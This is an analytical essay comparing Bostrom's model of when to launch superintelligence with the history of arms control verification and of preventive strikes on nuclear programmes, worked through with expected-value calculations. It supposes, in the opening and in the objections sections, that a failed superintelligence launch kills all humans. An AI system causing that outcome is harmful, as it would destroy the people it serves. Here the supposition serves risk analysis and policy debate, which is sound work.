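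In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shares human goals could cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing.

In his simplest model, society must either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, everyone's annual risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if the risk of failure is below

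1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60 = 33%. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

The 97% figure depends on giving distant years full weight. If people discount the future by 3% a year, 40 years of life expectancy is worth about 18 present years, and 1,400 years is worth about 33. The limit on risk then falls to 44%. Bostrom applies this discount rate in his more detailed models and also allows for people valuing each additional year somewhat less than the one before.

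### Why it may be worth waiting

A society that can choose when to launch has a reason to wait, because safety research may lower the risk. But people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at p and falls continuously at a rate r, and derives the delay that gives living people the longest expected lives:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, society should launch at once. The table works out the results for an initial risk of 50%, without discounting.

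| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The falls are proportional, so a 10% fall takes the risk from 50% to 45% in the first year. The best delay is longest when progress is moderate, because slow progress makes waiting pointless and fast progress soon makes the launch safe enough. Discounting usually favours a longer wait, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries more than the value of the next few decades. With a 3% discount rate, the best delay in the second row rises from about 9 years to 15.

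Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters. Before anyone has built a superintelligent system, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once one exists, they can test it under restrictions and use it for safety work, so the risk may fall quickly for some months and more slowly afterwards. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then wait a few months or years before full deployment. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, society should use the results to decide when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance.

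The model's constant death rate is a weakness. A rate of 1/40 matches a life expectancy of 40 years, but it implies that 2.5% of people die each year, or 200 million of the 8 billion people alive. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The model therefore makes short delays look about three times as harmful as they are.

This can reverse the result. In the first row of the table, waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which saves 40 million people on average. During that year 62 million people die. An immediate launch would have had a 50% chance of saving them, so waiting also loses 31 million lives on average. That is fewer than it saves, so the best choice is to wait at least a year, even though under the formula, launching immediately is best.

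### Objections to Bostrom's model

One objection is that superintelligence might not be the only way to greatly lengthen lives, since ordinary medical research or narrower AI systems might also slow ageing. If people could expect 200 more years without superintelligence, the simple model's limit on acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 86%, but waiting would do much less harm because few people would die during a delay.

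Bostrom acknowledges that an effective treatment for ageing could considerably postpone the best launch date. In one test, he lets the death rate fall to 1/1,400 once society can build superintelligence. The best pauses become longer, though not dramatically so at a 3% discount rate. At 1.5%, they can become very long when the initial risk is high. He thinks such a treatment is more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away. But he does not estimate its probability and factor it into his main results, so those results apply mainly to people who think the treatment is unlikely.

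Extra years may also lose most of their value after a normal lifespan. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would justify much longer delays. He replies that people may be content with 70 years only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that many old people value staying alive, but it is weak evidence about how much anyone would risk for an additional thousand years.

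The most serious objection is that the model leaves out future people. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that many living people care about later generations, so even a model of their interests should include this concern. A simple extension of Bostrom's calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that humanity's later future is worth F years of life to each person now alive, and that this future is equally good with or without superintelligence. Launching is then worthwhile if (1 − x)(1,400 + F) is greater than 40 + F, where x is the risk of extinction. This gives

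x < 1,360/(1,400 + F).

| Value of later generations (F) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,400 years | 49% |
| 14,000 years | 9% |
| 140,000 years | 1% |

The limit on acceptable risk would be higher if superintelligence also improved the distant future or protected humanity from other dangers. But modest concern for later generations lowers it substantially, even if the number of future lives is far below Bostrom's own estimate of 10^52.

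Haggstrom also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He expects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

The model has a related problem with how harm is distributed. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest slightly more than 1,400 years would then pass the test. Hardly anyone would approve it, although it is no worse for the average person than a 97% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom does argue that giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor would favour an earlier launch, but that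 argument is about who gains most from the gamble and leaves open whether anyone may impose it on people who refuse.

Bostrom's general reply is that the paper examines one moral perspective and leaves the interests of possible future people for later work. He says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could drive research into secret programmes or lead to oppressive enforcement. Haggstrom objects that policy-makers may take the conclusions literally anyway. Bostrom's reply protects him from the charge that he recommends accepting a 97% risk, but it also means that the 97% figure isn't enough to determine what a government should do.

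### Why finite stakes support both safety spending and large risks

Jones's and Bostrom's conclusions are compatible, even though a high value on life justifies heavy spending on safety in Jones's work and a dangerous launch in Bostrom's. When safety costs only money, a high value on life favours spending more. When the risky technology is itself expected to lengthen lives, that value applies to both the gain and the loss, so the comparison depends on how many years of life are on each side.

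A larger potential benefit strengthens the case both for accepting the risk and for paying to reduce it. In Bostrom's simple model, launching superintelligence at a 20% risk gives people 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years of life instead of 40, so they should accept the gamble. But lowering the risk from 20% to 19% would add 14 years to each person's life expectancy, so they should also pay a great deal to make the launch safer.

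A conflict arises when waiting is the only way to reduce the risk. Suppose a treaty delays superintelligence by five years and lowers the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%. This avoids 400 million expected deaths (5% of 8 billion). About 310 million people would die during the delay, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so the delay causes 248 million expected deaths. The treaty therefore saves a net 152 million lives in expectation. If enforcing it might start a war that would kill 2 billion people, the treaty breaks even when the risk of that war is 7.6% (152 million divided by 2 billion).

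If superintelligence would not lengthen lives, the delay would cause no deaths and the break-even risk of war would be 20%. If it would lengthen lives but the treaty lowered the risk from AI by only three percentage points, the treaty would avoid 240 million expected deaths, fewer than the delay would cause, and would not be worthwhile even with no risk of war. For a government that counts only living people, the case for a risky treaty therefore depends on how much superintelligence would lengthen lives as well as on the danger from AI.

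## Arms control treaties and the acceptance of imperfect verification

Governments can rarely count on the parties to a treaty to keep it, because a state that cheats will try to hide the violation, but calculations about treaties often assume compliance. Since 1945 American officials have repeatedly had to decide whether to sign agreements that an adversary might break without their knowledge.

### The Baruch Plan

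In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, told the other delegates that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*).

Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every plant capable of making dangerous amounts of bomb material, and would control the world's uranium and thorium. This would make inspection easier, because any such plant run by a state would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

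Baruch acknowledged that inspection would be imperfect, quoting a 1945 declaration in which the American, British and Canadian leaders warned that no safeguards could guarantee against bomb-making by "a nation bent on aggression". He relied on swift and certain punishment. A state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Because the five great powers could each veto punishment under the UN Charter, Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for violations of this agreement.

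The plan failed partly because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of the steps. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its arsenal only as each stage of international control took effect, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the commission voted on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

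Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates had privately called the veto clause "unrealistic" from the start. They had a point, since punishing the Soviet Union by force would have meant a major war whether or not it had a veto. But a milder plan might also have failed. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the introduction to the Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

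Baruch's speech did not compare the danger of a treaty that might miss some violations with the danger of having no treaty. A government that considers any unpunished violation intolerable sees no reason to make that comparison, but it still faces the consequences of having no treaty, which in this case were an arms race without inspections. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s it and the United States had more than 60,000 warheads between them.

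### Kennedy's comparison of risks

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but could continue testing underground. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Soviet government. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect most other tests.

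In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, President John F. Kennedy (1963) acknowledged that secret violations were possible, as were secret preparations for sudden withdrawal, and that tests millions of miles out in space might escape detection. But he thought that illegal tests offered little gain for their cost and the risk of discovery, and that unrestricted testing, an arms race and new nuclear powers were far greater dangers. He concluded that the treaty was "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race".

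Two weeks later, Kennedy (1963) made the comparison more precise in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. He argued that nothing another country gained from testing, even illegally, could stop American forces from surviving an attack and destroying the attacker. He also argued that unrestricted testing might weaken American security, because other countries could develop weapons more cheaply and quickly in the atmosphere than underground.

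This is an argument from finite stakes, although Kennedy also spoke of the world's "slide toward final annihilation". He estimated that a full nuclear exchange could kill more than 300 million Americans, Europeans and Russians in under an hour, and untold millions elsewhere. He never argued that so large a loss made every precaution worthwhile. He departed from this reasoning only on fallout, where he insisted that cancers among children were "not a statistical issue" even if their number seemed small.

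His comparison overlooks that the treaty left underground testing and weapons production unrestricted. The treaty could therefore prevent only part of the arms race, and only that part counts as a benefit to weigh against the risk of cheating. The United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after 1963, underground. However, the risk of cheating was also small, because a state that could legally test underground had little reason to test illegally elsewhere.

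### Objections in the Senate

Senators had greater worries about the test ban than secret tests. The Federation of American Scientists newsletter *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) reports that the hearings included little discussion of detection. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research chief, testified that a violator could not expect to hide an explosion of more than one kiloton in the atmosphere. A ten-kiloton test would be detectable 100 million kilometres away.

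Critics worried more about what the United States would give up. In testimony quoted in Time's *Of Treaties & Togas*, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force saw net military disadvantages in the treaty, partly because the country lacked an effective missile defence and had no bomb of 50 to 100 megatons. Lewis Strauss, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, expected the other side to break the treaty to America's disadvantage. General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers, doubted the country would keep its superiority.

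The physicist Edward Teller described how a breach might matter if the Soviet Union had installed a missile defence but not fully tested it. It could leave the treaty in a day and set off 100 or 500 explosions over the next week. If the system failed, the Soviet Union would have lost only a treaty, but if it worked, Teller said, "they will have won the world". The United States would need about three months to begin useful tests.

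George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, replied to concerns about delay by noting that a typical weapon system takes three to eight years to develop. This does not fully answer Teller, who imagined a system already in place. Brown gave a better answer by pointing out that most of the difficulty in missile defence lay in spotting incoming warheads early, telling them from decoys and handling many at once, problems that nuclear tests would do little to solve.

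The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the government kept an active underground testing programme, maintained strong weapons laboratories, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and improved its means of detection. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, promised all four. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

These precautions limited the harm that cheating could do, but they cost money. Hosmer (1963), in *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty*, put the cost at $1 billion in equipment and facilities, plus about $250 million a year. Craig Hosmer, a congressman who thought the treaty risky, may have had reason to choose high figures. But he was right that the cost of guarding against a breach belongs in the comparison. Some witnesses feared that so much preparation would speed up the arms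 race.

The breakout Teller had warned of did not happen. Neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again. Both let radioactive debris from underground tests drift across their borders, which the treaty forbade, but neither left the treaty over these violations. The treaty did less to stop other countries. China was determined to test despite it (National Security Archive, 2003) and did so in 1964.

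### Adequate and effective verification

By the 1970s American officials called the standard that Kennedy had applied "adequate" verification, meaning that it would reveal a violation before the violation could change the military balance. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, considered total certainty unobtainable and asked what scale of evasion would be militarily significant.

The standard influenced what negotiators chose to limit. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced limits on missile launchers in 1972, partly because satellites could count silos and submarines more easily than missiles or warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, extended control to some weapon features by adding counting rules and requiring visible differences between types (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

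*SALT II*, a paper by Milburn and Watman (1979) for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University, defines verification as adequate when the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation. Verification need not produce proof that would satisfy a court, because a government can act on suspicion by demanding an explanation or threatening to drop the same restraint itself.

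They also calculated the chance of catching a secret new missile. The Soviet Union would have to hide its development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only a 50% chance of detecting each stage, the chance of missing all four would be

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

Milburn and Watman thought a 50% chance of missing any one stage was far too pessimistic. But multiplying the figures for each stage assumes that hiding one does not make it easier to hide the next. If a single deception could conceal the whole programme, the chance of missing it would be as high as 50%. The calculation is most convincing for large missiles, which need long flight tests at known sites and take about ten years to reach deployment.

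A simple model shows why the penalty matters as much as detection. Suppose a state gains G from a violation that stays secret and loses L if another state discovers it, and that the chance of discovery is d. Cheating does not pay if dL is greater than (1 − d)G, which means

d > G/(G + L).

If the loss from discovery would be four times the gain from success, a 20% chance of discovery is enough to deter a violation, but if the loss would be only a ninth of the gain, the chance must exceed 90%. The formula also depends on the violator losing its gains on discovery. If it keeps them and faces no penalty, even certain discovery will not deter it.

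Critics of SALT focused on this weakness. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* accused the Carter administration of ignoring Soviet deception and the problems of defining a violation and enforcing compliance. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that the Soviet Union had been willing to commit violations, many of them militarily significant. It cited a large missile-tracking radar and the SS-25, which the Reagan administration considered a forbidden new type of missile.

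The radar supports both sides of the argument. American satellites found it in 1983, before the Soviet Union had finished it, and Soviet leaders later admitted that it broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The radar also had little value for shooting down American missiles, so verification met the standard of adequacy. But the prospect of detection had not deterred the Soviet Union, which began the project even though satellites were almost certain to find something so large.

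### The INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. President Ronald Reagan promised "effective" verification, which his supporters presented as stricter than "adequate" verification. In practice the two standards were similar. A speech filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond.

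The difference was that inspectors could now visit missile sites at short notice. They could also tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how they used a detector that distinguished the two missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze told senators that no inspection system could rule out hidden Soviet missiles. But a hidden force would become less reliable over time, because the Soviet Union could not flight-test the missiles without revealing them. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported similar testimony from the former CIA director William Colby, who thought the Soviet Union could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force".

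The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* objected that the treaty set no penalty for violations, and that past violators had kept their gains. Later events partly supported this objection, because the United States detected a Russian violation but found no penalty that would make Russia reverse it. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. In 2018, the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* found little sign that Russia acknowledged the missile's range. The United States withdrew in 2019, which freed both countries from the treaty's limits.

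Tolerating a little cheating also creates a risk that a treaty's members will neglect other precautions. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) argued that weak detection may tempt a state to cheat, and that people who wrongly believe a treaty has removed a threat are less likely to develop other defences.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The worst known case of secret cheating involved the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with no inspections. States began signing it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975, banning the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

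American leaders accepted these terms largely because they expected to lose little. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers thought the weapons had limited use for a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. On that view, a Soviet violation would hardly affect the military balance.

The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. More became known after scientists defected, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat,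 claimed in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat had prepared smallpox for use in missiles.

The standard of adequate verification is much harder to meet for biological weapons. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between the superpowers, but a small stock of a contagious virus could start an epidemic. The equipment for making these weapons also looks much like the equipment for making vaccines, and there are no flight tests to reveal the work.

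It is less clear how much harm the treaty itself did. The United States had given up its own weapons before the treaty, so refusing to sign would not have restored the balance. The Soviet Union might also have run a large programme without a treaty. The treaty may have made other governments complacent about defences such as vaccines, but it also gave later Russian leaders a legal commitment to acknowledge and other states a rule against such weapons. A full judgment would have to weigh these benefits against the risk that the Soviet stocks would kill millions of people, which may have been avoided partly by luck.

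### The Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes unequal duties, since it lets only five members keep nuclear weapons. In return for agreeing not to have them, the others get a promise of disarmament talks and help with peaceful nuclear energy, which the treaty recognises as every member's right.

This bargain gives states a reason to join but also spreads knowledge and equipment that can serve a weapons programme. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats.

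Some members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have cheated. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the world learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA responded with the additional protocol. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments have sometimes attacked suspected nuclear programmes instead of relying on inspections.

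In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, but the difference does not measure the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because his forecast may have been too high even without the treaty. Comparing members with non-members does not measure it either, because states that do not want nuclear weapons are more willing to join.

A hypothetical example shows how large this selection problem can be. Ninety states that each have a 1% chance of starting a nuclear weapons programme join the treaty, while ten states that each have a 20% chance stay out. Members are then one-twentieth as likely as non-members to start a programme, even though the treaty has not changed any state's behaviour.

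Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used states' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each state was to make such commitments, and accounted for this when comparing members with non-members. Membership was still associated with a lower chance of pursuing nuclear weapons. They concluded that the treaty had helped to limit the weapons' spread.

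This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a state's general attitude to treaties may not capture every relevant difference between states. India and Pakistan, for instance, stayed out partly because each faced a particular rival. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few unusual cases can greatly affect the estimate. The result supports the claim that the treaty reduced the number of weapons programmes, but it doesn't show how many wars or deaths this prevented, which a government would need to calculate the treaty's expected value.

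### Why stricter inspection can prevent agreement

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why more inspection often fails to remedy imperfect verification. In their model, two rivals could save money by both arming less, but each needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure the other is complying. The same access may reveal where those forces are and how to destroy them. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness would reveal cheating without leaving either side vulnerable to attack.

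Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this conflict in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. By their estimate, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The model helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union first limited things they could monitor from a distance, such as atmospheric tests and missile silos.

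Besides fear of exposure, a state may refuse inspectors because it plans to cheat, or reject a treaty because it expects to win the arms race. Political change can also make rivals accept access they previously considered too dangerous, as the INF inspections show.

The model suggests that a government should consider the chance of rejection when deciding how much inspection to demand. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to the United States if its rival complies, and stricter inspection makes both cheating and acceptance less likely.

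| | Loose inspection | Strict inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival accepts | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that it then cheats in secret | 10% | 1% |
| Expected value if secret cheating costs 30 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Expected value if secret cheating costs 100 | −0.8 | 1.8 |

In the third row, the loose treaty is worth 0.8 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30) = 4.8, more than twice as much as the strict one. If secret cheating does much more damage, as it might with a contagious weapon, the loose treaty is worse than no treaty, and the government should insist on strict inspection even though the rival will probably refuse.

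An arms race without a treaty might lead to the same catastrophe as secret cheating under one, so treating cheating as an infinite loss would not settle whether to accept a treaty.

### After New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for regular inspections. Woolf (2011) reports in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that many American and Russian analysts supported negotiations on a new treaty because they wanted to preserve parts of the inspection system in the 1991 START treaty.

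New START's verification system broke down before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer did not provide for inspections.

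New START, the last treaty limiting the size of the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. After that, each country could legally load more warheads onto its existing missiles, and neither had a treaty right to inspect the other's bases.

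## The use of force against nuclear programmes

A government that doubts whether a treaty will stop a rival's weapons programme may consider attacking the programme instead. Like Kennedy when he argued for the test ban, a government that argues for a preventive attack accepts one danger to avoid a larger one, but an attacker deliberately creates the danger it accepts. For each attack considered since 1945, the facts that matter are the loss the government feared, how likely officials said it was, the harm they were prepared to accept, and what followed.

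### Preventive war against the Soviet Union, 1945–54

Before the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought war between two nuclear-armed blocs was almost certain unless a single authority controlled the bomb, so he wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. He expected the Soviet government to give way. But in a 1948 letter he accepted that a war might leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", and he still thought the war would be worth fighting. Russell later denied having supported preventive war, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959.

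The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped found game theory and design the first atomic bombs, thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable. If war is inevitable, waiting only gives the enemy time to arm. According to his 1957 obituary in Life magazine, he said in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry. The committee concluded that the attack would not make the country surrender and that Soviet armies could still advance into Western Europe.

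The case for attacking therefore depended on how much of the later danger a preventive war would remove. Kennedy estimated that a full nuclear exchange would kill more than 300 million people. If a preventive war killed 2.7 million people and removed that danger completely, it would save lives on average as long as the later exchange was at least 0.9% likely. If it killed 30 million and removed only a fifth of the danger, the later exchange would have to be at least 50% likely.

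Presidents Truman and Eisenhower rejected preventive war. NSC-68, a secret 1950 review of American strategy, argued that a first strike would not force a surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant. In a memo in September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment. In December 1954, however, his government adopted a policy paper stating that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war".

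The war that Russell and von Neumann expected never came. They were wrong to think it inevitable, but the risk may still have been substantial, as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 suggests.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how much the United States stood to lose. The Joint Chiefs thought the missiles would strengthen a Soviet first strike, while the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought they would hardly change the nuclear balance because Soviet weapons could already reach American cities. Kennedy worried that if he tolerated the missiles, the Soviet Union might move against West Berlin.

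The Joint Chiefs recommended a large air strike and then an invasion. The general in charge of planning the air strike told Kennedy that he could not promise to destroy every missile, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which stopped further deliveries and left time to negotiate. Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviet Union would go all the way to war at "between one out of three and even", according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return the United States promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

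If such a war would have killed 300 million people, a one-in-three chance of it amounts to 100 million expected deaths. Kennedy could defend running that risk only if he thought the alternatives were even more dangerous. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later wrote that the risk of nuclear war might have been as large as 1 in 100, which would mean 3 million expected deaths. The peaceful outcome is weak evidence about which of them was right, because it was only about one and a half times as likely under Bundy's estimate (99%) as under Kennedy's (67%).

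There is evidence that the blockade of Cuba in 1962 was safer than an invasion would have been. The CIA thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were about 42,000, with roughly 100 short-range nuclear weapons that American planners knew little about. The blockade had hidden dangers too, since American ships harassed a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. But the blockade gave both leaders days to change course, which an air strike would not have done.

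### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, feared that Iraq would use it to make bombs as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. He did not say how likely this was, but he invoked the Holocaust and promised that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against it. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel attacked before the reactor was running partly because a later strike might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

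Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. The fear that prompted the raid also had some basis. Hal Brands and David Palkki (2011) studied captured Iraqi recordings and found that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons so that he could fight a conventional war against Israel without fearing nuclear retaliation.

Other scholars think the raid sped up Iraq's programme. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that inspectors and French technicians would have made secret production difficult. Before the raid, Iraq was moving towards a weapons option without a firm plan. Afterwards, Saddam ordered a secret programme based on enriching uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, claimed that its staff grew from 400 to 7,000,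 but his reliability is in doubt.

Both sides may be partly right. The raid closed the plutonium route, and France never rebuilt the reactor, but the attack also gave Saddam a stronger motive to seek a bomb and led Iraq to hide the work from inspectors. The secret programme had not yet produced a bomb when the Gulf War of 1991 interrupted it. Begin could not have foreseen that war, so Iraq's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that his decision was a good one.

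### North Korea, 1994

In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed fuel containing enough plutonium for five or six bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The CIA thought it more likely than not that the country already had one or two bombs. William Perry, the US defence secretary, had a plan to destroy the site from the air and was confident that it would work. The danger was that North Korea would respond by shelling Seoul, the South Korean capital, which was within range of its artillery.

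Military planners told President Clinton that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, thought it might kill a million people in all. No adviser could say how likely a limited strike was to start such a war.

Clinton prepared to send reinforcements and seek sanctions, but former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and obtained an offer to negotiate. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring. In return, it would receive fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons.

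The freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors that could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But it secretly pursued uranium enrichment. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb four years later.

Suppose that a strike on North Korea in 1994 had a 30% chance of causing a war that killed a million people, or 300,000 expected deaths. If the strike would have prevented North Korea from ever having an arsenal, it would have prevented as many expected deaths as it caused if that arsenal carried a 10% chance of a war that killed 3 million. If the strike would only have halved that danger, the chance would have to be 20%. North Korea has not used a nuclear weapon, but the danger continues, so nobody can yet say in hindsight that the 1994 deal was the better choice. Given what officials knew at the time, the deal had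 the advantage of not risking an immediate war.

### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

In November 2001 American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met leaders of al-Qaeda, which had carried out the 11 September attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice-President Dick Cheney responded that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind argues that this principle shaped later policy, including the decision to invade Iraq.

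Cheney's rule of treating a 1% chance as a certainty multiplies the expected harm by 100. If a nuclear attack on a city would kill 200,000 people, a 1% chance of it amounts to 2,000 expected deaths. A war that killed 100,000 people to remove the threat would appear under the rule to save a net 100,000 lives, but on average it would cause 98,000 more deaths than it prevented.

Manson's objection to the strongest precautionary principle applies here too, because an invasion might itself have a 1% chance of helping terrorists obtain a weapon, for example by scattering a defeated state's scientists and materials.

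A more charitable reading is that Cheney wanted officials to act before they had proof. A 1% chance of nuclear terrorism is large enough to justify urgent and costly steps, such as questioning the scientists and securing Pakistan's nuclear material. It can even justify a war if the war would remove the risk entirely and the feared loss is more than 100 times the harm of the war. To justify a war that killed 100,000 people, the feared attack would have to be one that would kill more than 10 million.

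The Bush administration's public case for invading Iraq in March 2003 rested on more than a 1% chance that Iraq would acquire a nuclear weapon. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 judged that Iraq would probably have one before the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. President Bush said the country could not wait for proof that might come as a mushroom cloud. On 7 March, the head of the IAEA reported that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

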